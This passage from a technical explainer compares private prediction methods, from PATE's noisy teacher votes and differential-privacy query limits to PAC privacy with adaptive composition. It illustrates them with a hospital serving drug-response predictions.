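| Glyph | Interactive | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

The interactive method in the last row compares the teachers' votes with the student's predictions and takes a label from the teachers only where the two clearly differ.

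The 2018 changes helped most on SVHN, where the teachers answered six times as many queries for about the same ε and the student's accuracy rose by almost nine percentage points. The original paper also tested the method on predicting whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. After 500 answers at ε = 1.44, the student was 93.94% accurate, compared with 93.81% for the non-private model, a difference well within sampling error.

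These results were strong for their time, but the guarantees are looser than they may appear. At ε = 1.97, an attacker starting from even odds could still guess membership correctly up to 88% of the time under the general bound. The limit is about 70% for the interactive result on Glyph, and that experiment had 65 million training images to divide.

The student's accuracy is also higher than a voting service would deliver, because a doctor who queried the teachers directly would get the accuracy of the noisy vote. Papernot and colleagues measured that accuracy at 93.18% on MNIST and 87.79% on SVHN, several points below their best students. Those students had also learned from thousands of unlabelled images.

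### Whether another noise shape would do better

Laplace and Gaussian noise belong to a family of distributions whose density at x is proportional to exp(−|x|^p/σ), with p = 1 for Laplace and p = 2 for Gaussian. In *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried 20 values of p between 1 and 4 on the votes of the original 250 MNIST and SVHN teachers, at equal ε. Label accuracy was about the same for every p from 1 to 2.5 and slightly lower above 2.5.

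They also simulated votes to see how often each noise shape returned the true winner. With two classes, values of p slightly below 2 did best, by a small margin. With 25 classes, the choice of p mattered more, and the best value was very close to 2. Changing the shape of the noise therefore offers little further gain.

The tie between Laplace and Gaussian noise on the real votes is less certain. Rinberg and colleagues prove privacy when a record adds or removes a vote, but in PATE a changed record can switch a vote from one class to another. To keep the same privacy bound when votes can switch, Laplace noise must double, while Gaussian noise must grow by only about 41%. Gaussian noise might therefore perform better under PATE's definition.

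### The price of splitting

Papernot and colleagues divided the training records equally among 250 teachers. The average MNIST teacher was 83.86% accurate, compared with 99.18% for one model trained on all the records. On SVHN, which has more data, the figures were 83.18% and 92.8%. Teachers tend to make different mistakes, so voting recovers part of the lost accuracy, and the noisy vote on MNIST reached 93.18%.

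Using fewer teachers would make each one better, but the vote could tolerate less noise. If the hospital doubles the number of teachers and the winner keeps the same share of the vote, the winner's lead doubles. The hospital can then double σ without making a wrong winner more likely, which cuts the worst-case privacy loss λ/σ² to a quarter. This works only while the teachers remain good enough to agree. On Glyph, Papernot and colleagues got steadily better results as they went from 100 teachers to 5,000, but even with 5,000 teachers, each had 13,000 images.

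If a hospital with only 964 patients divided their records among 250 teachers, each teacher would get fewer than four patients' records. With 20 teachers, each would get about 48, but even a unanimous vote would produce a lead of only 20 votes. To keep the chance of a wrong winner below 1%, σ could be no more than about 6.1, and under worst-case accounting a single answer would have a privacy loss of ε ≈ 1.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Each further query would add to that loss.

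## How many queries can differential privacy support?

The Gaussian vote needs little noise to protect a single answer. But a service has to protect all its answers together, so the noise in each vote must grow with the number of queries, T.

The Rényi losses of T answers add up to at most Tλ/σ² at order λ, which converts to ordinary differential privacy with

ε = Tλ/σ² + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1).

Raising λ increases the first term and decreases the second. The sum is smallest at λ = 1 + σ√(ln(1/δ)/T), where it equals

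ε = T/σ² + 2√(T ln(1/δ))/σ.

T and σ now appear only in the ratio √T/σ, so σ must grow in proportion to √T to keep ε fixed. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the ratio is 0.144, so σ ≈ 6.9√T votes.

The noise grows with √T rather than T because some answers make a patient's presence in the data look more likely and others less, so their effects partly cancel. Splitting ε equally among Laplace votes with δ = 0 would lose this advantage, and the noise scale would be 2T votes, or 200 votes for 100 queries.

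With 250 teachers and two classes, the Gaussian noise affects a unanimous vote and a 200–50 vote as follows:

| Queries (T) | σ, in votes | Chance of reversing 250–0 | Chance of reversing 200–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 219 | 21% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 693 | 40% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 6,930 | 49% | 49% |

At about 1,300 queries, the noise's standard deviation reaches 250 votes, which is the total number of teachers. A hospital answering 50 queries a day would reach that point in 26 days. To keep the chance of a wrong answer on a unanimous vote below 1%, the hospital could answer only about 120 queries with 250 teachers. Answering T queries at that error rate takes about 23√T teachers, or 23,000 for a million queries. Even with one patient per teacher, the 964 patients in the LORIS cohort could support only about 1,800 queries.

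An exact calculation for Gaussian noise lowers the factor from 6.9 to about 5.3, which raises the limit from 1,300 queries to about 2,200. Loosening ε to 8 allows about 50 times as many queries, but the guarantee would then barely limit membership guesses. Data-dependent accounting can also help, though the hospital can't promise in advance how much. On the Glyph task, Papernot and colleagues report ε = 2.03 for their confident aggregator, compared with 8.42 under standard composition.

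### How many records each answer needs

Each teacher also needs enough records to learn from. PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, a framework from 1984, provides a way to estimate how many. It assumes that the records come independently from an unknown distribution and that an unknown rule from a known class labels them. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a rule that mislabels at most a fraction α of new cases from the same distribution.

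The number of records depends on the VC dimension of the class, V, which measures how flexible its rules are. V is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. A cut-off on one measurement has V = 1, because it can label any single patient either way but can't flag the lower of two readings without also flagging the higher one. A halfspace flags a patient when a weighted sum of d measurements passes a cut-off, and has V = d + 1. A logistic regression on six numbers therefore has V = 7 if it returns only hard labels.

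Dwork and Feldman proved that about V/(εα) records are enough for one private answer, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can work with substantially fewer. Without privacy, about V/α records are enough.

Patients rarely follow any rule exactly, since two people with identical measurements can respond differently to the same drug. The agnostic setting allows for this by defining α as the error beyond that of the best rule in the class. Dwork and Feldman needed about V/(εα³) records in this setting. Dagan and Feldman (2020), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, reduced this to V/(εα²), which is 20 times fewer records at α = 5%. Their algorithm picks a rule at random, favouring rules that fit the data, and flips its answer with probability α. The flip keeps the probability of either label from becoming so small that one record could change it by a large factor.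 A second algorithm needs V²/(εα) + V/α² records. The best known lower bound has V in place of V², and it is not known whether this gap can be closed.

Answering T queries takes about √T times as many teachers, and hence √T times as many records, as answering one query. The number of queries therefore grows at most with the square of the size of the training set, as Stemmer (2024) points out in *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction*. A hospital with ten times the patients could answer about a hundred times as many queries.

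### Paying only for contested queries

Standard composition charges the same for a unanimous vote as for a tie. The sparse vector technique, which dates from about 2010, charges only for the contested queries:

1. Set a threshold for the winner's lead and add Laplace noise to it once.
2. For each query, add fresh Laplace noise to the lead and compare it with the noisy threshold.
3. If the lead is above, report "above" and keep the same noisy threshold.
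4. If it is below, report "below", count one contested query and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop after a preset number of contested queries, c.

Suppose removing one patient lowers the lead by one vote on every query. Lowering the noisy threshold by one vote would produce the same run of "above" results. This single shift offsets the change on every query, so a thousand "above" results weaken the privacy guarantee no more than one does. The total number of queries still matters a little, because the largest of T noise values grows roughly with log T, and the leads must be large enough that this noise doesn't push them below the threshold.

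Papernot and colleagues thought the technique would not help PATE, because its usual form adds privacy loss for each answered query and their method answers a constant fraction of queries. Bassily and colleagues changed it so that the contested queries add the privacy loss instead, and combined it with a test called distance to instability. This distance is the number of records that would have to be added or removed before one more change could alter the answer. It is impractical to compute for an arbitrary program, but with teachers, the winning answer's lead in votes minus one can be used instead.

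If the noisy distance exceeds the noisy threshold, the mechanism releases the winning label without adding noise to it. Otherwise it returns no label. Releasing the exact label is safe because the mechanism rarely releases one that would be different if a single record changed. The distance for such a label is zero, and the noise pushes it above the threshold with probability at most δ/(2T).

The number of contested queries depends on how accurate the teachers are. If each teacher errs on at most a fraction α of the queries, then more than a third of the teachers err together on at most a fraction 3α of the queries. When some rule in the class is perfect, the method of Bassily and colleagues therefore needs about V√(T/α) records, while plain composition needs V√T/α. At α = 1%, their method needs a tenth as many records for the same number of queries, or answers a hundred times as many queries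 with the same number of records.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records for each unit of V. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it can answer about 10,000 queries and get 1% wrong, compared with 0.1% for a non-private model. In the agnostic setting, it can answer only about 250 queries, with an excess error of 6%, compared with 3% for a non-private model.

The constants are substantial, though. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula behind the accuracy theorem requires about 8,300 teachers to answer 100 queries, one of them contested. A million queries with one contested require only 12,700, so uncontested queries add few teachers. If 1% of the million are contested, the number rises to 1.7 million. The theorem guarantees the right label on every uncontested query simultaneously, and a real system might do well with fewer teachers. But contested queries usually make up a steady share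 of the total, so the required number of records still grows with √T.

### Queries known in advance or drawn from the data

Further progress depends on how the queries are chosen and revealed. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of questioner. An offline questioner submits all the queries at the start. An oblivious questioner also fixes them in advance but reveals them one at a time. A stochastic questioner draws queries from the same distribution as the training records, and an adaptive questioner chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

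If the hospital has the full list of queries in advance, it needs only about V log T records, a result that Yan credits to Amos Beimel, Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer. This is enough because a simple class can label a known list in relatively few ways. A cut-off can label T readings in only T + 1 of the 2^T possible ways, and Sauer's lemma limits any class to roughly T^V. The hospital can privately choose one of these labelings, and the number of records it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of labelings. This approach suits PATE, where the public images are available beforehand, but not a web page that doctors consult one patient at a time.

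Queries arrive one by one, but they resemble the training records because they are drawn from the same distribution. Nandi and Bassily (2019) use this resemblance in *Privately Answering Classification Queries in the Agnostic PAC Model*. They first pick a rule from the class and relabel all the training records with it, so that at least one rule in the class fits every label. Then they draw a new training set from the relabelled records and run Bassily and colleagues' method on it.

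With ε held at a constant such as 0.1, answering up to 1/α³ queries this way takes about V/α² records, the same order as learning without privacy. At α = 5%, that covers about 8,000 queries. The relabelling also removes a flaw in the earlier agnostic guarantee, which allowed about three times the error of the best rule, or about 30% error when the best rule is wrong 10% of the time.

Nandi and Bassily use the private labels to train a final classifier, which can then answer any number of queries. For a fixed α, the number of training records needed grows as V^1.5 and no longer depends on T. Their guarantee protects only the training records and treats the queries as public, even though queries in a hospital also contain patient data.

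### Everlasting prediction

*Private Everlasting Prediction* (Naor, Nissim and colleagues, 2023) proved that a hidden predictor can't run forever without eventually amounting to a published model if it relies only on its original training set. Suppose someone asks about every possible input, many times over and in random order, and for each input keeps one of the answers at random. The kept answers form a complete classifier that is about as accurate as the predictor, and it is private because building it is only post-processing. The predictor therefore needs about as many records as private training does. For a cut-off on a continuous scale, private training is impossible with any finite number of records.

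The way out is to learn from the queries as well, which means protecting them too. Under Naor and colleagues' definition, someone who sees every answer except the one to a particular query should learn little about that query. This protects a doctor's patient from other users, though not from the hospital. Their predictor works in rounds:

1. Split the n labelled records into about n/V parts and train a classifier on each.
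2. Answer queries by a noisy majority vote, using a version of the sparse vector technique that charges only when the vote falls between two thresholds around one half.
3. After roughly (n/V)² queries, find a rule in the class that fits the labelled data well, and relabel the queries with it.
4. Use the relabelled queries as the training set for the next round.

Step 3 is necessary because the answers from one round may not all fit a single rule. Each new training set is larger than the last as long as n exceeds roughly V². The algorithm also halves its error allowance every round, so the total error stays bounded. About V² labelled records are therefore enough for the predictor to keep answering queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

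That result describes a rate of growth. Nobody could run the algorithm as written, because the formula for the size of the initial training set includes a constant above ten billion and the relabelling step does not run in polynomial time for a general class.

Another weakness is that a few queries from outside the data distribution could spoil the training set for later rounds. Stemmer addressed this in 2024 by requiring accuracy only on genuine queries, which may be as few as a fraction γ of the total, and letting an adversary choose the rest. This requires about 1/(αγ) times as many records. The factor 1/α arises because an adversary can make every query contested, and 1/γ because only the genuine queries are useful for retraining. At α = 5% with half the queries genuine, the combined factor is 40.

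Stemmer also noticed that "everlasting" was not quite accurate. A meaningful δ has to be much smaller than one over the number of people protected, and that number now includes everyone who appears in a query. As T grows, δ must shrink, and the required number of records slowly increases. Stemmer's relaxed privacy definition prevents this increase by separating δ from T.

Stemmer found efficient algorithms for two simple classes. One covers rules that require each of d measurements to lie in a given range, and needs a number of records proportional to d. The other covers rules that compare one of d measurements with a cut-off, and needs only about log d records. Private training is impossible for both classes when the measurements are continuous.

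### Shrinking the set of candidate rules

All these results break down if the queries are unlike the training data, because the teachers may then disagree on most of them. Yan's 2026 method makes sure that the disagreements run out. It assumes two classes and a perfect rule, and for a list of queries fixed in advance it works like this:

1. Split the records into parts and, for each part, find the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on it.
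2. When a query arrives, measure the share of rules that vote for each label. If the noisy share is clearly on one side, return that label at no lasting cost.
3. If the share is near one half, call the query hard, return a label by tossing a fair coin, and restart the test with fresh noise.
4. From then on, allow only rules that agree with the coin toss, and choose the best remaining rule for each part again.

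The class can label the T queries in at most about T^V ways. At a hard query, one of the two labels matches at most half of the remaining labellings. The coin picks that label with probability one half, so each hard query has at least an even chance of halving the number of labellings that remain. After about V log T hard queries, only one labelling is left, so all the rules agree on every later query and no more hard queries can occur.

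The coin flip may well give the wrong label and eliminate the true rule, but the error grows by only a small fixed amount with each hard query. A query is hard only if some of the chosen rules predict each label, so whichever label the coin gives, at least one of those rules remains, and it was already nearly as accurate as the best.

To offset that growth, the size of each part must increase by a factor of the square of the number of hard queries, to about V³ log² T records. The number of parts must be about V^0.5 log^1.5 T to account for the privacy loss from the hard queries and keep the noise small across all T queries. Multiplying the two gives a total of Õ(V^3.5 log^3.5 T) records, where Õ hides constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

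This argument fails when the questioner is adaptive, because there is no fixed list to shrink. For example, if the questions are about a cut-off on blood sugar, then after each coin toss the questioner can ask about the value halfway along the remaining interval. On a continuous scale, this can go on forever.

Yan uses a different remedy for halfspaces. Each rule is a point in a space whose coordinates are its weights and cut-off, and each query defines a flat surface that separates the rules answering yes from those answering no. A hard query has rules on both sides. Yan's method then restricts all later rules to the surface, which places the query on their decision boundary. In the blood-sugar example, the cut-off moves to the contested value and stays there, so the questioner has no interval left to halve.

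Every such restriction removes at least one dimension, so after at most d + 1 hard queries only one rule is left, however the questioner chose them. The line between two rules on opposite sides must cross the surface, so the surface always contains a candidate. Yan scores the rules with a measure of fit under which any point on that line fits at least as well as the worse of its two ends. This keeps the errors from compounding and gives a bound of Õ(d^5.5 log T) records.

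These bounds improve on √T only when T is very large. With six measurements and all hidden constants set to one, the general bound becomes better than V√T at about 10¹⁵ queries, and the halfspace bound does so at between three and four billion.

### Which methods work with any learner

The table gives the growth in the number of records for fixed ε, δ and α, leaving out smaller logarithmic factors.

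| Method | Queries for which the bound holds | Records | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy vote with composition | Any | V√T | Any |
| Bassily and colleagues | Drawn from the data | V√T, with a better constant at low error | Any |
| Nandi and Bassily | Drawn from the data | V^1.5 | Must search the class for a rule to relabel with |
| Naor and colleagues | Drawn from the data | V² | Must search the class every round |
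| Stemmer | A fraction γ drawn from the data | V²/γ | As above, but efficient for two simple classes |
| Yan, general classes | Fixed in advance | V^3.5 log^3.5 T | Must find the best rule that obeys every coin toss |
| Yan, halfspaces | Adaptive | d^5.5 log T | Halfspaces only |

Only the first two are model-agnostic in practice. Bassily and colleagues' mechanism stops once it reaches its limit of contested queries, whatever the cause. A malicious user could therefore shut the service down by sending borderline cases, but the privacy guarantee would still hold.

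Yan's proof is more delicate because it adds up the privacy loss from the hard queries and relies on the shrinkage argument to show that there are few of them. That argument holds only if the learner always finds the best permitted rule, which no training program for neural networks guarantees. If the learner misses that rule, or if the queries are adaptive when the proof assumed a fixed list, the number of hard queries could exceed the bound and the stated ε would no longer hold. Stopping the service when the number of hard queries reaches the bound would restore the guarantee for any learner, because each record still affects only one part. However, the service might then end before answering all the queries.

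The formulas are not very informative for deep networks, because a network's VC dimension tends to be at least as large as its number of parameters. If the VC dimension V is 36.5 million, the parameter count of the Wide-ResNet that Zhu and colleagues used, then V^3.5 is about 3 × 10²⁶.

Adaptive queries matter most for security, since an attacker searching for a decision boundary bases each query on the last answer. Research has progressed further in a related setting where the true label arrives after each prediction, as when the hospital later learns whether a patient responded. *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* (Sanyal, 2026) measures a class by its Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that the worst sequence can force on the best non-private learner. If this dimension is finite, a private predictor can keep its expected number of mistakes below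 a limit that does not depend on T, although the limit is extremely large and the sequence must be fixed in advance. Earlier work that Sanyal describes allows adaptive queries, with mistakes growing as log² T. Neither result covers a cut-off on a continuous scale, which has V = 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

When the training set is fixed and no true labels arrive later, Yan's halfspace result is the only one of these bounds that allows adaptive queries and grows more slowly than √T. Yan leaves open whether this is possible for every class with a finite VC dimension, and whether such a predictor could also protect the queries.

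## How does PAC privacy set noise by measuring disagreement?

A Gaussian vote adds the same amount of noise to a unanimous result as to a close one. Under PAC privacy, the hospital measures how much each answer depends on the choice of training records and adds noise in proportion. If the choice makes no difference to an answer, the hospital adds no noise.

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2023) defines the guarantee through a game. A data holder draws a secret dataset at random from some distribution, processes it and shows the attacker the output. The attacker knows the distribution and the processing method and has unlimited computing power. The attacker wins by making a guess about the dataset that meets a criterion fixed in advance, such as correctly stating whether it contains one patient's record. The processing is PAC-private if no attacker can win more often than a stated rate. The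 name comes from PAC learning because the attacker's task resembles a learning problem, although here the aim is to prove that learning will fail.

Xiao and Devadas (2025) note in a later overview, *PAC Privacy and Black-Box Privatization*, that the guarantee also covers attackers who know less about the distribution or the method, because they can never do better than the fully informed attacker.

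The game requires a random secret, but a hospital's records are not random draws from a known distribution. The hospital therefore creates the randomness by training the serving model on a randomly chosen part of its pool of records. The guarantee protects the choice of records, but not facts about the pool as a whole.

### From information to a limit on attacks

Mutual information measures how much an output reveals about a secret. It is the attacker's uncertainty about the secret before seeing the output minus the average uncertainty afterwards. Uncertainty here means entropy, the sum of −p ln p over all possible secrets, where p is the probability of each. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

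If the secret is one of 128 equally likely subsets of the pool, the attacker starts with ln 128 ≈ 4.85 nats of uncertainty. Suppose an output reveals only that a certain patient is in the secret subset. If half the subsets contain that patient, 64 candidates remain, and the output has revealed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit.

Let p₀ be the attacker's best chance of winning before seeing the output, and p the chance afterwards. Xiao and Devadas proved that

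p × ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ mutual information.

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between winning at rate p and winning at rate p₀. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The proof compares the real game with a sham one, in which the attacker receives an output computed from a different, independently drawn secret. That output doesn't help the attacker, who therefore wins the sham game at most p₀ of the time. Mutual information equals the KL divergence between the two games. Recording only whether the attacker won discards information, and discarding information can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. The mutual information therefore limits the gap between the two winning rates.

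For membership guesses from even odds, p₀ is ½. If the total mutual information is at most B and B is small, the inequality becomes approximately

p ≤ ½ + √(B/2).

This simpler limit is always valid, but it is looser when B is large. At B = 1/4 nat, it gives 85.4%, while the exact inequality gives 83.8%. At B = 2⁻¹⁰, both give 52.2%. Once B reaches ln 2, the exact limit is 100%, so it guarantees no protection.

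The same B limits every other kind of attack, and only p₀ changes. For example, Xiao and Devadas calculate that if an attacker starts with a 1% chance of guessing which of 100 values a record holds, a B of one nat can raise that chance to at most 36%. But one nat is more than ln 2, so it does not limit a membership guess that starts at even odds.

In an early PAC privacy experiment, researchers trained a small network on a random half of 70,000 handwritten digits and added enough noise to its 24,790 parameters to limit the information leak to one nat. Accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.5%, but at one nat the general inequality guarantees no protection against membership inference.

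### The noise rule

Suppose first that the output is a single number, and let V be its variance across all the possible secrets. If the hospital adds Gaussian noise with variance σ², the mutual information is at most ½ ln(1 + V/σ²), which is never more than V/(2σ²). To keep the leak from one answer within b nats, it is enough to set

σ² = V/(2b).

This formula depends on the model only through V, which the hospital can measure by running the model on different secrets. The method therefore works with any learning algorithm.

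When the output is a vector, the hospital calculates the covariance matrix of the possible outputs and finds its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions along which the outputs vary without correlation. If the variances along these directions are λ₁ to λ_d, the noise variance along direction i is

√λᵢ × (√λ₁ + … + √λ_d)/(2b).

The information bounds for the separate directions then add up to b. This division of the noise has the smallest total variance possible for that bound. A direction along which all the outputs are the same gets no noise.

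Measuring disagreement can greatly reduce the noise needed. Xiao and Devadas considered publishing the average of a random half of 60,000 small photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers. Under this rule, noise with an average length of 0.28 was enough to limit the leak to one nat. A worst-case calculation that used only the permitted range of each number required noise 63 times as long.

The number of possible secrets is usually enormous, so the data holder must estimate the covariance from a sample, and the guarantee therefore has a small chance of error. Sridhar, Xiao and Devadas (2024) found an efficient way to do this and applied it to random forests and several other standard algorithms. Those methods release a single result, but a prediction service must release many.

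### One secret among 128 subsets

In *PAC-Private Responses with Adversarial Composition*, which first appeared in January 2026, Zhu and colleagues extended the approach to long series of predictions. They limit the secret to 128 possible subsets, so they can calculate the covariance exactly instead of estimating it. Using the setup from their experiments, the hospital would put each patient's record in 64 of these subsets, picked at random, train a model on each subset and answer every query with the same secretly chosen model.

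Because each record is in exactly half the subsets, an attacker starts with even odds of guessing whether any given patient is in the secret subset. Using 128 subsets keeps the chance of blindly guessing the whole secret subset below 1%. Tossing a coin for each of the 964 patients instead would give 2⁹⁶⁴ possible subsets, too many to train a model on each.

With the LORIS cohort of 964 patients, each model would train on about 482 records, ten times as many as each of 20 teachers would get in a noisy vote. Any two subsets also share about half their records. The larger training sets and the overlap both make the models more likely to agree.

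The hospital must use the same secret subset for every query. If it picked a new one each time, after ten queries there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of the serving models had trained on a given patient's record. An attacker who wanted to know whether the hospital had ever used that record could guess yes and almost always be right.

To answer a query, the hospital runs all 128 models and writes each hard label as a vector, with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class. It calculates the covariance of the 128 vectors and uses it to set the noise. It then adds this noise to the secret model's vector and releases the class with the largest entry. For the first query, all 128 vectors have equal weight in the covariance.

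The amount of noise doesn't reveal which subset is secret, because the hospital calculates it from all 128 models and the earlier noisy answers. An attacker who knew the subsets and saw those answers could calculate the same amount. When noise is based on local sensitivity, the amount can reveal information about the secret data.

### A split of 100 to 28

Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient will respond to the drug, and all 128 models predict yes. The answer would be the same whichever subset was secret, so V is zero, the hospital adds no noise and the answer reveals nothing about the secret.

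Now suppose that 100 models say yes and 28 say no. The two possible vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart. The variance along the line between them is

2 × (100/128) × (28/128) = 0.342,

and the noise variance along that line is 0.342/(2b). At b = 2⁻⁴ this is 2.73, which gives a standard deviation of 1.65. The released label differs from the secret model's label if the noise carries the vector past the midpoint, 0.71 away. That happens 33% of the time. At b = 2⁻³² the standard deviation is about 27,000, so the released label is practically a coin toss.

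The same calculation gives the chance of a flipped label for other splits:

| Split among the models | b = 2⁻⁴ | b = 2⁻⁸ | b = 2⁻¹² | b = 2⁻¹⁶ | b = 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128–0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 127–1 | 2% | 31% | 45% | 49% | 50% |
| 100–28 | 33% | 46% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| 64–64 | 36% | 46% | 49% | 50% | 50% |

At small budgets, a single dissenting model is enough to make the answer random. A noisy vote would usually still return the majority label when one teacher in 128 disagrees, if it had few enough queries to answer. PAC privacy does well only if the models often agree completely.

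The rule also adds more noise than necessary. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) proved that the covariance bound is exact only if the noisy output is Gaussian, which a label with added noise is not. The hospital also releases only the winning class, not the whole noisy vector. In the 100–28 example at b = 2⁻⁴, the released label carries about 0.038 nats of the 0.0625 allowed. At very small budgets, removing the excess noise would hardly improve the answers, since contested labels would still be close to coin tosses.

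### Why earlier guarantees failed for adaptive queries

If the attacker fixes all the queries in advance and the noise in each answer is independent, the leaks add up. Earlier answers may narrow down the candidates, but averaged over all possible earlier answers, the remaining candidates disagree on a later query no more than the original candidates did.

An adaptive attacker can defeat this averaging by choosing each query based on earlier answers. Suppose the attacker has concluded from those answers that the secret is either subset 17 or subset 80, with equal odds. The attacker then asks about a patient on whom model 17 disagrees with the other 127 models. If the hospital still treats all 128 subsets as equally likely, it calculates a variance of 0.0155 from the 127–1 split and adds little noise. For the attacker, though, the split is even and the variance is 0.5. When b is small, the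 answer therefore leaks about 32 times as much as the hospital intended.

In *Automated and Provable Privatization for Black-Box Processing*, Xiao (2024) had already proved a composition theorem for adaptive queries. It uses two limits on how much each answer can leak: b, for an attacker who has seen nothing, and b′, for the worst belief that any attacker could hold. Zhu and colleagues show that if the hospital makes b′ about as small as b, it must add enough noise for the worst case on every contested query. They also show that if it lets b′ be much larger, the bound on the total leak eventually grows with the square of the number of queries.

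### Tracking what the attacker knows

Zhu and colleagues' solution is for the hospital to keep track of what a perfectly rational attacker would believe. It starts by giving each of the 128 subsets a probability of 1/128. After each answer, it updates them with Bayes' rule. If r is the noisy vector, m_s is the vector that the model for subset s produced and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, then

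new probability of s ∝ old probability × exp(−½ (r − m_s)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − m_s)).

Subsets whose models gave an answer close to the noisy vector become more likely, and the others become less likely. In the 100–28 split at b = 2⁻⁴, if the noisy vector lands exactly on "yes", the probability of each of the 100 subsets behind that answer rises from 0.78% to 0.84%, and the probability of each of the other 28 falls to 0.58%. At b = 2⁻³², the same event would change the probabilities by about one part in a billion.

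For the next query, the hospital weights the 128 models by these probabilities when it calculates the covariance. In the example with subsets 17 and 80, it would now see an even split, just as the attacker does, and add noise with 32 times the variance.

The leaks then add up in a simple way. By the chain rule of mutual information, the total leak is the sum of what each answer reveals to someone who has already seen all the earlier ones. The queries themselves reveal nothing more about the secret, because the attacker chose them using only earlier answers. Each answer reveals at most b nats on average, because the hospital set the noise for exactly what the attacker believed at that point. T answers therefore reveal at most

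B = T × b.

The proof assumes that attackers learn about the choice of subset only from the answers. Users could pool what they learn, so the hospital needs a single running belief that covers everyone's queries. Users see only the winning class, but the hospital updates this belief with the whole noisy vector. This allows for an attacker who knows more than any real user.

For a million queries at b = 2⁻³², B is 1,000,000/4,294,967,296, or about 0.000233 nats. Half of that is 0.000116, and adding its square root, 0.0108, to ½ gives the earlier limit of 51.08% on membership guesses. Zhu and colleagues give these limits for other budgets and numbers of queries:

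| Budget per query | 1 query | 100 queries | 10,000 queries | 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸ nats | 54.4% | 91.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2⁻¹⁶ nats | 50.3% | 52.8% | 76.9% | 100% |
| 2⁻²⁴ nats | 50.02% | 50.17% | 51.73% | 67.1% |
| 2⁻³² nats | 50.00% | 50.01% | 50.11% | 51.08% |

The total leak grows in proportion to T, but the attacker's advantage over guessing grows only with √T. For a fixed B, the standard deviation of the noise must therefore grow with √T, as in the Gaussian vote. But PAC privacy also multiplies this noise by the disagreement among the models, so a unanimous answer stays exact however many queries the service handles.

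At 2⁻³² nats per query, the service could answer about 477 million queries before the limit on the success rate of membership guesses reached 73.1%, the same limit that differential privacy gives at ε = 1. The two guarantees still aren't equivalent, because the PAC limit depends on the random choice of subset.

The accuracy the hospital gains by tracking the attacker's belief depends on the budget. For a yes-or-no label, it could skip the tracking and treat every contested query as an even split, which is the worst case. At b = 2⁻⁸, this would raise the chance of flipping a 127–1 label from 31% to 46%. At b = 2⁻³², it would make practically no difference because the label is essentially random either way. Tracking matters more for larger budgets and for numerical outputs, where even a modest increase in noise always reduces accuracy.

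### Why accuracy levels off

Lowering b from 2⁻¹⁶ to 2⁻³² increases the noise variance on a contested query about 65,000-fold. Yet in Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 87.90% to 87.79%.

The flip table shows why. At b = 2⁻¹⁶, contested yes-or-no labels are already within about one percentage point of a coin toss, so more noise can hardly make them worse. Unanimous answers have no noise to increase. With two classes, accuracy therefore approaches

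(share of queries that are unanimous) × (accuracy on those queries) + ½ × (share that are contested).

With more than two classes, noise can only change the answer to a class that at least one model predicted. If the models are split between "cat" and "dog", for example, no amount of noise can produce "lorry". The noise adds nothing to the entry for a class that no model predicted, so that entry stays at exactly zero. The entries for the predicted classes always add up to one, so at least one of them is above zero, and the largest determines the answer.

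The level at which accuracy settles also puts a lower bound on how often the models disagreed. On the film reviews, accuracy was 16 points lower at 2⁻³² than without noise. Replacing the contested labels with coin tosses can lower accuracy by at most half the contested share, so the models must have disagreed on at least 32% of the reviews.

At the smallest budgets, the service in effect returns the models' label when they all agree and guesses when they don't. A doctor would see an equally definite label in both cases. The hospital could publish the noise covariance with each label so that doctors can tell which answers to ignore. The privacy guarantee allows this because it already assumes that attackers know the covariance.

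The noise rule alone doesn't explain the high accuracy at large budgets. At b = 2⁻⁴, it should flip a 100–28 label a third of the time, yet noise at that budget lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.09 points, probably because the secret had leaked. Each trial submitted all 10,000 test images in turn, for a total budget of 625 nats, while identifying one subset among 128 takes only 4.85 nats. As the hospital's running belief settles on a single subset, the weighted disagreement shrinks toward zero, and so does the noise.

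Zhu and colleagues' simulated attack supports this reading. At b = 2⁻¹², the attacker identified every member correctly after 600,000 queries, which used a total budget of 146 nats. At b = 2⁻⁴, the service would use that much in about 2,300 queries. The accuracy at large budgets therefore comes mostly from answers that the service gave after its protection had run out. A hospital choosing b should look only at accuracy figures for budgets that still give a useful limit at its expected number of queries.

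### Why confidence scores need more noise

Suppose all 128 models predict that a patient will respond, with probabilities that average 0.85 and have a standard deviation of 0.05. With hard labels, the variance is zero because the models agree, so the answer is exact. With scores, the variance along the line between the two classes is 0.005, and the resulting noise would reverse the prediction about 27% of the time at b = 2⁻⁸ and about half the time at b = 2⁻³².

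Using scores therefore gives up the unanimous answers that keep accuracy from falling sharply. When Zhu and colleagues added noise to the scores instead of the labels and then picked the class with the highest noisy score, accuracy at 2⁻³² was 50.2% on the census task, compared with 85.8% for hard labels. On CIFAR-10 it was 33.4%, compared with 87.8%.

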